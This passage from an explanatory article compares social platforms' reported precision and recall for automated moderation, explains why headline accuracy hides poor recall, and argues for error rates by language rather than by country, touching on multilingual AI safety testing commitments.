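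| Instagram | All 24 official languages | 97% | 73% |
| X | 7 languages | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| TikTok | By country | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | By country | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube | By country | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| Pinterest | Not at all | 96% | 93% |

The recall figures imply that YouTube's software found fewer than two in every 1,000 violating items and X's found nearly all of them. This difference is more likely due to how the platforms calculated recall than to how well their software performed. X also reported almost none of its individual moderation decisions as automated, so its recall may describe only a small part of its moderation.

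Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% alongside a recall of 52%. Both can be true because most posts are harmless. If 2,900 of a million posts broke the rules, software with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 1,508 of them, miss 1,392 and wrongly remove about 63 others. That is about 1,455 errors in a million decisions, or an accuracy of 99.85%, which rounds to 100%. A regulator who compared languages by accuracy would see almost no difference between a language in which the software caught half the violating posts and one in which it caught none.

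Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language. A result for Ireland mostly describes English posts and could hide a complete failure in Irish. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of posts, or can't because of the type of content. Without that information, a platform can't measure the gap between languages.

The EU rule also leaves out many languages spoken in the EU, such as Basque and Turkish, because they are not official EU languages. Sabadin and colleagues want regulators to require results for the populations that use a service, as part of the risk assessments that large platforms must already carry out under EU and British law. For a platform with many Tamil users in Britain, that could mean publishing error rates in Tamil.

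AI developers made a more general promise in the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, which recognise the need for tests in under-represented languages and cultures. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes these commitments and notes that most multilingual safety tests cover only 10 to 20 languages. A developer could honour the commitment by testing how its chatbot refuses requests in Swahili, without anyone measuring how a platform that uses the model treats Swahili posts.
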